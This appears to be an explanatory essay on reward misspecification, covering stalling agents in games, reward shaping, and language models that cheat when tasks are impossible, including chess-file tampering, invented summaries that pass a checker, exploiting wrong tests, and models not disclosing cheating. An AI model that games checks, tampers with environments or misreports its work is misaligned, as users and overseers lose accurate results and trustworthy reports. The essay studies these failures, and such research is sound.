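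The same bias helped when an episode could end only by the agent reaching the goal. Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so that every step carried a penalty of about 0.69 and the reward contained no information about the expert. In the simpler worlds, the agent still learned to complete the task. They averaged their results over only three training runs, but this comparison supports their explanation well, because an agent can learn nothing from a constant penalty except to finish.

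Another common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive and encourages stalling. Jena and colleagues consider an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent can copy the expert until the last step and then alternate between expert and other moves forever. They calculate that this earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618, as it almost always is in practice.

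Both biases arise because an ended episode implicitly gives a reward of 0 from then on. That is worse than continuing for an agent that expects positive rewards, and better for one that expects negative rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised agent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's own death is the worst possible outcome. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, makes death the best possible outcome.

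### A clock in the rules

A serve clock avoids this problem by penalising only the refusal to play. The two-player version of Tennis in PettingZoo, a library of games for several agents, has one. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, a player who does not serve within 3 seconds of receiving the ball gets −1, and the timer starts again. A player who refuses to serve for a minute therefore gets −20, nearly as bad as losing a whole set without winning a point.

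With the clock, the agent gets the same reward for each refusal as for a lost point, which lowers the stalling threshold to zero. Long rallies carry no extra penalty.

The documentation acknowledges that the clock makes the game no longer purely zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is not always the other's gain. A normal point gives +1 to one player and −1 to the other, but when the clock expires, the serving player loses a point and the opponent gains nothing. This matters for algorithms that estimate one player's prospects by reversing the sign of the other's.

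In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) changed the reward in Tennis, Double Dunk, Othello and Video Checkers because one player could stall any of these games forever. Under the new rule, a player who stalled for several hundred frames would lose the game and receive the negative reward for losing.

They then trained agents by having them play against themselves. The Tennis agent learned to move quickly to the best spot for receiving a basic serve and stay there. Black and colleagues call this strategy simple but effective, though they measured its performance against an opponent that moved at random. The rule removed the reward for refusing to serve, but the agent still learned very little tennis. The researchers did not train a comparison agent without the rule, so the experiment cannot show how much stalling the rule prevented.

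### Endless rallies in simulated tennis

In a third version of tennis, the agents served but then tried to keep the rally going. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) introduces a match simulator with ten tactical choices, such as a wide serve, a blocked return or a defensive lob. Each choice has set odds of winning the point, losing it or continuing the rally. The opponent is a skill setting that shifts those odds.

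Mohan reports that early agents often reached the limit of 750 steps with the match unfinished, having learned to avoid all risk in "endless defensive loops". Mohan attributes this to too small a penalty for long rallies and an initial reward that made an overly defensive policy the best one. Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches, raised the penalty per step, rewarded attacking shots and changed the odds of rallies continuing. A tie-break rule also gave each unfinished match a winner by comparing sets won, then games, then points.

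A tie-break that awards the win to whoever is ahead at the time limit removes the losing player's reason to run out the clock, but it gives the leading player a reason to do so.

The final agent won all 50 of its matches against an opponent of skill 0.50, and 98.2% in a longer test of 500 matches. It also won 98% against a stronger opponent of skill 0.55. Matches in the longer test averaged 550 steps, well under the limit. But the agent still blocked about 94% of returns and played defensive lobs on more than 60% of its rally shots. Mohan estimates that professional players block roughly 20–30% of returns and play defensive lobs on 5–15% of rally shots.

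The published odds partly explain this. Before adjustments for fatigue and the opponent, a lob wins the point 6% of the time and loses it 5% of the time, so an agent that only lobs wins about 55% of its points. An aggressive shot wins 16% of the time and loses 15%, which gives about 52%. Defensive play is therefore slightly more effective in this simulator, and a reward for winning gives the agent no incentive to abandon it.

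The reward also favours long rallies. Mohan lists stronger step penalties among the fixes, but the reward function in the same paper adds 0.05 for each shot that keeps a rally going. An agent that only lobs would get about 0.40 per point from this bonus, compared with 0.11 for one that only attacks.

This preprint, by one independent researcher, is weak evidence about any particular fix. Mohan made several changes together and did not test the penalties separately. Mohan says ordinary matches often lasted 800 to 1,500 steps, so reaching the 750-step limit did not prove that an agent was stalling. The paper claims that cutting the penalty for a lost point from 5 to 1 produced balanced play, but the final agent blocked even more often than early agents, which had blocked 87% of the time.

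Comparing learning algorithms is more informative. A simpler learner chose the lob for 75.5% of its decisions and won one match in 100. The final agent also lobbed heavily but nearly always won. Defensive play alone therefore does not explain the losses, and a better learner nearly eliminated them while still playing defensively.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Most of these repairs alter both the best policy and the learner's experience, which makes it hard to tell which alteration mattered. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that affects only the learner. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

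F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, these rewards cancel almost completely. With discounting, the first two are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so Φ(s₁) cancels when they are added, and the same happens at every later step. If the final situation has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy's return from the same starting point therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

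Other added rewards lack this protection. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward repeatedly. If the reward had been the change in a potential that rises towards the goal, the cyclist would have lost as much reward riding away as it gained riding back, ignoring discounting. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not differences in potential. They also proved that any change other than adding such a difference or rescaling the rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

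In tennis, a designer could use a potential to reward the agent for reaching the ball without encouraging it to prolong rallies. If every position in which the agent can reach the ball has a potential of 0.5, then without discounting the agent earns 0.5 when it enters such a position and loses 0.5 when it leaves.

Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these added rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potentials. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. If positions with the ball in play start with high estimates, the agent keeps serving until enough lost points have corrected them. It may learn to win by then and escape the local optimum. Otherwise, it will probably stop serving again.

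Potential-based shaping cannot remove a stall that the reward favours. Suppose an agent at γ = 0.99 faces three counters and an opponent that never errs, and the designer gives this pile a potential of 5. Shaping now penalises each wait by 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05, which is large for a step penalty and adds up to a discounted total of 5 if the agent waits forever. But an agent that plays on and loses receives the full penalty of 5 at once, plus the −1 for losing, for a return of −6. Waiting returns −5, so it is still better by 1, as it was before shaping.

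This makes shaping a good test of the cause. If shaping ends a stall and the agent then earns more under the original reward, the stall was a failure of learning. If the stall continues, the result is less clear, because the designer may have chosen unhelpful potentials.

The test works only if the potentials also cancel when an episode ends. Every true ending needs a potential of 0, or the agent gets a bonus for reaching some endings rather than others. A step limit can also prevent the potentials from cancelling. Suppose there is no discounting and the learner wrongly treats the limit as a termination. If an agent starts in a position with a potential of 0.5 and stalls there until the limit, its added rewards sum to 0, but if it finishes the game they sum to −0.5, so the shaping encourages stalling. If the learner treats the limit as a truncation, its estimate of the unplayed part includes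 the missing −0.5, and the shaping no longer favors stalling.

Sometimes a designer wants the best policy to change. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars it could not sense. When the reward penalised only collisions, the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars, and it succeeded less than 10% of the time when Hao tested it with the widest pillars. Hao then added a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres. The clearance rose to 47.9 millimetres and the success rate stayed above 88%, but the arm's path became about 19% longer.

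Despite its name, the added term is a direct penalty and not a difference in potential, and Hao intended it to change the best policy. Making the original collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten runs. Likewise, if the reward favours stalling, preventing it requires changing what the agent gains by stalling or adding a rule against it.

### Limits in place of penalties

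An agent will accept a penalty whenever the forbidden behaviour is worth more to it than the penalty takes away. A constraint instead limits the behaviour directly. In the counter game, for example, the software could accept three *wait* commands and then reject any more.

Osei proposed both approaches for the cleaning robot that can hide dirt under a rug, but tested only a penalty. The robot has 40 steps to deal with four pieces of dirt on a grid of 25 squares, and it can carry one piece at a time. Its sensor score rises by 1 when it picks up or covers a piece of dirt, and doesn't change when it takes the dirt to the bin. Osei also used potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin.

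After 500 episodes of training on the sensor score and the shaping, the robot covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then trained another robot with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying a piece at the end. Covering now gained 1 and lost 2, so leaving the dirt alone was better. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces, with the same sensor score of 23.

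The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei trained the second robot for 800 episodes and drew half of each training batch from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its cleaning fell back towards the level of the robot without the penalty. The penalty discouraged the robot from hiding dirt, but the robot apparently needed examples to learn the longer job of delivering it.

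The case for a strict limit rests on an equation that Osei proves for this environment:

rise in sensor score = pieces delivered + pieces covered or still carried at the end

If the software allowed at most K pieces in the last group, the robot would have to deliver at least the rise in its score minus K. That minimum would hold in every episode, whereas a penalty only discourages the behaviour. Osei did not run this version, and tested the trained robots on only one layout.

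Osei's check of the equation also contains two inconsistencies. For the second robot, it lists one piece of dirt as covered or still carried. That robot covered none, so it must have finished still carrying the piece, yet Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment. For the first robot, the check lists a rise of 2, but the score rose from 20 to 23. Neither inconsistency undermines the proof, but they make the experiment a less convincing confirmation of it.

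Even a strict limit would not get the robot to clean, because a robot that never moves would satisfy it. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties that software can check automatically, found this kind of inaction in practice. When training used only a penalty, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

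## Language models that face a task they cannot win

A cleaning robot that never moves gets no penalties for hiding dirt. A language model with an impossible task could similarly avoid a penalty by continuing to work without ever finishing. It could also break the rules to get a result, or admit that it has failed.

When a program checks the finished work, an unfinished task usually scores the same as a failed one, so stalling gains nothing. Admitting failure also counts as failing. If the task cannot be completed within the rules, only breaking them can raise the score.

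### Chess against a much stronger engine

In the best-known test of this kind, published in 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had language models play chess against a far stronger chess program. According to Fortune (2025), the models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them do things other than play chess. Two *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were quick to interfere with the game's software. These were OpenAI's o1-preview and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet interfered when the researchers prompted them to.

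Playfun paused Tetris with a button that the game provides, and its game never reached a result. A chess model that tampers with the software instead tries to end the game with a win that did not come from its moves.

Critics questioned whether the models had broken any rule. The prompt did not forbid changing the game's files, and a programmer who wanted to see how a chess program behaves when it is losing might change them without hesitation. But a request to win at chess normally implies winning by legal moves. The two sides disagree about the intended objective, which the definition of specification gaming depends on.

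Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, measured how much the prompt's wording matters. They reran a chess evaluation that Dean Valentine had published in September 2026, in which a model plays Stockfish without being told the opponent's name. The model's workspace also gives it access to a chess engine, and asking that engine for a move counts as cheating. Valentine told the model that the test would measure its ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, so that it referred to the model's chess ability with other players.

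| Agent | Games with cheating, original sentence | Games with cheating, new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 games. GPT-6 Astra went from cheating in 18 games to cheating in three, and Claude Fable 5.1 went from six to none. The exact rates are uncertain with so few games, but GPT-6 Astra's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

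The opponent was just as strong under both prompts, so a hopeless game was not enough by itself to make the models cheat. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence makes it unclear what the tester wants, because it sets an obviously impossible task: no language model can beat the best chess engines through its own play. One reasonable reading is that the tester wants a system that wins with whatever tools are available.

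But the new sentence also changes the information the model has about its opponent. If the prompt implies ordinary players, the model may be less likely to ask for help because the game seems winnable without cheating. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model both that it is playing Stockfish and that it must choose its own moves. The unclear instructions would be to blame if the cheating stopped, while the hopeless position would be the better explanation if it continued.

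The shortcut in Valentine's test also differs from the one in the 2025 study, so the rerun does not show how often o1-preview or R1 would have interfered under a clearer prompt. Its results do suggest that readers can learn little about a model from a single cheating rate in a chess test unless they also know the prompt.

### Cheating in games that can still be won

An easily won position is useful for testing cheating as well as stalling. In *CheatBench*'s own board games, a model plays chess or Go against another model from a favourable starting position, again with access to an engine. If the model cheats there, a lost position cannot be the reason, or at least not the only one.

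Other tasks in the benchmark look possible but are not. In a writing task, the grader reports a tie only if the text nearly matches another candidate's, and otherwise rates it lower. In a drawing contest, every valid entry comes sixth, behind five invented rivals. In a protein-design task, the checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. A model can submit its own work in all three, but it cannot honestly get the result the prompt asks for. The researchers left clues in each workspace that lead to the other candidate's text, the judges' criteria or the accepted sequences. Trying to use a clue to get that material generally counts as cheating, but finding the clue does not.

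| Agent | Writing | Drawing | Protein design | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5% | 90% | 35% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% | 0% | 70% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 40% | 90% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Grok 4.7 cheated in every episode, including those that began from a good position, so being unable to win does not explain its behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that explanation much better, since it almost always cheated when honest work could not pass and never cheated in the board games. But asking an engine for a move is a different act from opening a file, and a model may do one more readily than the other. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of drawing episodes and 5% of writing episodes, although honest work was equally hopeless in both.

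Reminding models not to cheat helped some much more than others. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's average over ten categories fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. With a different reminder, which asked it to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, Gemini's average rose from 74.9% to 79.6%.

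A model's cheating rate can depend on its tools as well as its prompt. When Muse Spark 1.3 worked through its developer's own tools, it cheated in an average of 41.6% of episodes, excluding a category that runs as plain chat. With a general-purpose set of tools, it cheated in 96.6%. The same switch made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's average.

### A sales quota, an empty file and a wrong test

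Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models on office work and coding, in eight settings. Honest work cannot get the full score in four of them.

- In the sales setting, it is the last day of the quarter and the valid sales in the model's email do not add up to its quota. Other emails offer sales that it should not record, such as one that belongs to a colleague.
- In data entry, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file that describes one task is empty. The checking program looks only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format.
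- In two sets of coding problems, one easy and one hard, the model has three attempts to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong output. After each attempt, the model sees the output that each test expected.

In the other four settings, a model can complete the task honestly, but it scores higher if it doesn't. A customer service model can send its rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones. An email assistant can hide a message that recommends a rival assistant. Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for an incorrect answer or a harmful action.

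Every leading model the researchers tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and invented a summary in the format that would pass.

An invented summary is hard to defend, because no user wants a summary of an article that does not exist. The coding result is less clear, because a programmer who sees that a test requires a strange output may decide that the test defines what the user wants, and write code to match. Phan and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, where contradictory tests can lead a model to repair the problem openly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous,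 but reply that at least one model had a low exploit rate in most settings, which suggests that the right behaviour was clear enough to find.

A model gains nothing by waiting in any of the four impossible settings. If it never records another sale, it misses the quota, and if it never submits code, it passes no tests. These experiments are therefore a good test of whether models break rules or admit failure, but not of whether they stall.

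### An honest way out

In three of the impossible settings, the researchers allowed models to admit failure, to see whether they would. In data entry, they instructed the model in the prompt to skip any task it could not solve. In the two coding settings, the model could enter a "bailout" command and submit nothing.

When the prompt allowed models to skip tasks, the share of data-entry runs with an invented answer fell below 3% for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7%. The checker looks for an answer to every task, so skipping one presumably lost points, but most models still did so when allowed.

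The bailout command worked less well. Across the three settings combined, exploits fell sharply for the models from OpenAI and from xAI, which makes Grok, but stayed level or rose slightly for the rest. Exploits in data entry ended close to zero for all of those other models, so any rise must have come mostly from coding. The results may differ between settings because a broken task is easier to recognize in some than in others. An empty file is obvious at once, but a model that fails a test will usually check its own code first. By the time it checks the test, the feedback has shown it which output would pass.

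The coding settings offered the bailout command by default, so models already had an honest alternative when the main exploit rates for coding were measured.

The researchers also told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but again made less difference in coding. They point out that a real user could rarely write such an instruction, because it requires knowing the exploit in advance.

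*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose it.

### More exploits after training

Reinforcement learning appears to make this behaviour more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, in which developers made the second model by training the first further in reasoning. The second model had a higher exploit rate in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%.

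The smallest increase came from a pair of OLMo models. The first had already been trained on written reasoning from R1 and another reasoning model, so it probably started with some of their tendencies. Without that pair, the smallest increase is 56%. Averaged over models, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301% in coding settings, possibly because much of the training consists of coding problems.

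Greater skill could explain some of the increase. The researchers note that models without the extra training had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that cannot navigate the files cannot exploit the checker. Phan and colleagues report that two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, as expected of less capable agents, but also acted less often on the clues they found. Skill at finding the opportunity therefore does not explain the whole difference between older and newer models, though those models differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning.

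Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared had higher exploit rates at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which its exploit rate was lower at high effort.

The researchers could not tell how much the models were repeating exploits that had earned reward during training, and how much the exploits came from a general style of reasoning. Finding out would require access to the developers' training runs.

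### Long wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can also encourage a form of delay by making a language model's wrong answers longer in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), even when the extra length earns no more reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced the effect to a division in the update rule.

The rule belongs to a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the group:

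advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If half of the answers are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A right answer then has an advantage of +1 and a wrong answer −1. The update makes the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

Before it does so, GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer.

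| Length of the answer | Push on each token if wrong | Push on each token if right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | +0.001 |

Suppose that, partway through a hard problem, the model is equally likely to give its answer or to write "wait" and continue. The whole response will be 100 tokens long if it answers and 1,000 if it continues, and both responses will be wrong. The update penalizes the token that begins the answer ten times as much as it penalizes "wait", so the model becomes more likely to continue next time. When both responses are right, the update favors the shorter one, and the model learns to be brief.

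A discount factor also favours delay, because it gives a later loss a higher return. Here, however, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and so does running out of tokens without giving the correct answer. The reward gives a longer wrong answer no advantage, so the update rule is at fault. The learner that treated a step limit as a termination had the same kind of problem.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), whose published formula does not include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length, so dividing by that length changes nothing important.

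The corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty whether the answer is long or short. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gave extra weight to questions that the model got nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

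To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO and did about as well overall. A second model, built on Meta's Llama, showed the same difference in length.

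The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it does not measure the effect of dividing by length alone. But dividing by the standard deviation affects every answer to a question equally, so it does not favor long wrong answers over short ones. The division by length is therefore the more likely cause.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the update rule may account for part of the growth. They also found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote phrases such as "wait", and that answers with more self-correction were not necessarily more accurate.

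*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether the length effect distorts comparisons between training on right answers alone and training on wrong answers alone. Standard GRPO should favour shorter answers in the first case and longer answers in the second. The pattern of performance was the same after the experimenters switched to the corrected method, which suggests that correcting the length of answers need not change what a model gains from each kind of example. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, whose main claim is about length.

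### Loops and early endings in text gridworlds

A step limit lets a language model stall until the task ends. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models small grid tasks that other researchers had designed in 2017 for classic reinforcement learning agents. Each task has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and some also have a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid as text and had at most 50 steps. The prompt listed the possible moves but did not explain the goal.

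One task, Boat Race, is a small version of the speedboat problem. The agent is supposed to go round a circuit, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped onto an arrow, stepped back and repeated this until the game ended. Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the observed reward with GRPO. The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models also learned to loop.

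| Model | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no training on the task | Loop | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the task | Laps | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, after training | Loop | About 22 | About 0 |

If the games were equally long, going round the course earned slightly more here than the loop did, unlike in CoastRunners. Judged by the best known return, the loop is therefore a local optimum, like the refusal to serve in Atari Tennis. Çağatan and Zhao also describe the laps as the best policy and say that training never discovered it. The reward is still badly specified, because it is nearly the same for two behaviours that are almost 50 points apart on the hidden measure.

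Island Navigation produced the opposite of stalling. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses 1 point per step. The smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao think they mistook it for the goal, since reaching either one ends the game. Drowning quickly also lost fewer points than wandering until the limit, so training reinforced the mistake. Jena and colleagues found the same termination bias in agents that learned by imitation. In one training run, the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and scored close to the maximum, but other runs did not repeat this.

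A classic agent usually gets stuck because it has too little experience, as the learner did in the tennis example, but Çağatan and Zhao argue that a language model gets stuck because it starts out too competent. It can read the grid and head straight for the nearest reward, so it settles on a policy before trying the alternatives. Their baseline results fit this explanation only partly. Before training, all the Qwen models they later trained scored near the bottom on every task they checked, so whatever competence the models had did not yet bring them much reward.

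The usual remedies did not prevent these failures. A version of the algorithm that judged individual steps instead of whole games led to the same ones in both tasks where it was tested. In a task where an unsupervised agent can take a forbidden shortcut, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the bad policy, and a longer record of past moves made no difference. A small bonus for varied output changed little, and a bonus ten times larger made the models incoherent.

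Telling the model the goal helped Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version of the larger Qwen model without extended reasoning. Its hidden score in Boat Race was −9.06 when the prompt left the goal out and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao call its behaviour without the stated goal an exploit, but its observed reward in that case was −19.94, so it was not exploiting anything successfully and had probably not worked out what the arrows were for.

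## Whether stalling shows understanding

An agent that stops a game just before losing it seems to know three things: that a loss is coming, that stalling will prevent it, and that its designers did not want it to stall. An agent can know one of these without knowing the others. The chess program that gave up pawns to save a doomed knight had correctly found a line in which it lost the knight, but it was wrong that giving up pawns would prevent the loss.

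### Three programs that wait

Suppose three programs play against an opponent that never errs, and each faces three counters and waits on every turn. The first is a fixed program that always sends *wait*, whatever the size of the pile. The second is a trained program that looks up each command in its table, which estimates −1 for taking one or two counters and 0 for waiting. The third is a search program that tries each command in a copy of the game, finds that the opponent takes the last counter after either move, and waits.

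Only the search program has computed which reply would end the game. The −1 in the table predicts a low return, and someone could fairly call that limited knowledge that a loss is coming. But the entry would be the same if the software had simply penalized the agent 1 point for taking counters from that pile. The fixed program makes no predictions, and none of the three programs contains any information about what the designer wanted.

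A spectator sees the same moves from all three. An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and here all three predict waiting with certainty. The 2013 experiments with Atari Tennis are close to a real example. The trained agents scored almost the same as a player that held down one command, so anyone with only the scores would have struggled to tell them apart.

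It helps to know when an agent stalls. If it waits only at a pile of three and plays normally at other piles, it is not the fixed program, but it could still be the trained program, whose table also favours waiting only at certain piles.

Even a stall followed by an excuse can come from a simple mechanism. Dharna and colleagues include an account of Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and exchanges written messages with other players. Cicero generated messages that were honest about its plans, and a filter then rejected any that would hurt its position. When Cicero was about to do something a player would dislike, the filter rejected every candidate message, so Cicero went silent. It often opened the next round with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and the player often forgave it.

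Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, presumes that it apologised after the silence because people in its training data often do. On that account, a filter caused the silence and the excuse came from imitation, so Cicero need not have planned the two together, even though the same behaviour from a person would look like a plan to deceive.

### The dispute over mental terms

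Krakovna and colleagues write that specification gaming shows the "ingenuity and power of algorithms". Lehman and colleagues (2020), in a collection of stories about evolving programs, call such results creative. The best argument for these words comes from David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues. A program that learns by playing itself tries new strategies and keeps the ones that work. Over millions of games, these small discoveries can add up to a strategy that no person had found, and Silver concludes that the process itself is creative.

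This is a reasonable description of the training, but it does not show what the trained agent knows. Training may take millions of games to find a way of stalling, and the trained agent may then repeat it from something like a lookup table. Many stalls also take little ingenuity, such as refusing to serve in Tennis, which an agent can discover by doing nothing.

Dharna and colleagues go further in one case and write of programs' "understanding of the test". Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied programs that copied themselves and mutated. To block any mutation that made copying faster, they tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during it.

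This is a form of stalling, and selection is enough to explain it. Mutants that happened to stop on those inputs survived the test, while fast-copying mutants that carried on were eliminated. The surviving programs distinguished the test from ordinary conditions, so "recognise" is a fair word. "Understanding of the test" suggests that they knew what the test was for, and the experiment gives no evidence of that.

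Dharna and colleagues are more cautious about the NetHack agents that camped on the early levels, saying the agents did not know this was undesirable. The argument is that the agents had no way of finding out, because they received only observations of the dungeon and a score. METR makes the same argument about the speedboat, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented or how people meant the game to be played.

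A controller for an experimental fusion reactor learned to keep the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, explains that a human engineer would have known not to do this, while the controller had no such knowledge. The team removed those coils from the controller's commands and retrained it.

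This argument is only about what the designers want. An agent that knows nothing about its designers could still work out that it is about to lose and that pausing would prevent the loss. The argument is also much weaker for language models, which have trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Dharna and colleagues accept that these models have some of the common sense that earlier systems lacked, but observe that the models still exploit their tasks.

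In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned more generally against naming parts of a program after the abilities researchers hoped it had. Calling a procedure "understand" does not make it understand anything. He suggested giving the procedure a meaningless label and seeing whether the claim that it understands was still convincing. If *wait* were called "command 3", a log of the trained program would show only that it sends command 3 when the pile is three.

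His advice is useful in the case of a robot hand that people trained by choosing the better of two video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues write that it "learned to fool the human evaluator", wording that suggests the robot had some idea of what the evaluator could see. In neutral terms, people preferred clips in which the hand overlapped the object on the screen, and training made such clips more common. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

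But neutral labels can hide real differences between programs. The search program and the fixed program both send command 3, but only the search program has calculated the opponent's reply.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was more permissive. He argued that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and aims when this lets us predict its behavior, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. One of his examples was a chess computer. An opponent will predict its moves far better by assuming that it wants to win and sees obvious threats than by trying to trace its code.

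An aim is worth attributing to an agent only if it predicts more than a simpler description does. "It waits at three counters" predicts the trained agent's behaviour in the ordinary game as well as "it wants to avoid losing". The predictions differ only when the game changes, for example if the *wait* command stops working and the agent has another way to delay. An agent that wants to avoid losing should then use the other way, while an agent with a rule about *wait* has no reason to.

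### A formal account of intention

Saying that an agent paused *in order to* avoid losing implies that it had an intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what the agent would have done instead by assuming that it maximises its expected utility, which for a game-playing agent can be its return.

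Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition. Suppose an agent follows one policy when it could have followed another. It intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under the other policy would make that policy at least as good:

return from the actual policy ≤ return from the other policy, with the outcome guaranteed

An agent can have several reasons for an action, so the definition allows a set of outcomes, provided no smaller set would be enough. This condition excludes side effects. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire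 would do so.

In the counter game, the actual policy is to wait forever and the alternative is to play on. The table below gives both policies' returns under the original reward and under a reward that adds 0.1 for every *wait*, with γ = 0.99 and an opponent that never makes a mistake.

| Position | Wait | Play on | Play on, loss ruled out | Play on, bonuses guaranteed | Play on, both guaranteed |
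|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three counters, no bonus | 0 | −1 | 0 | – | – |
| One counter, bonus | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
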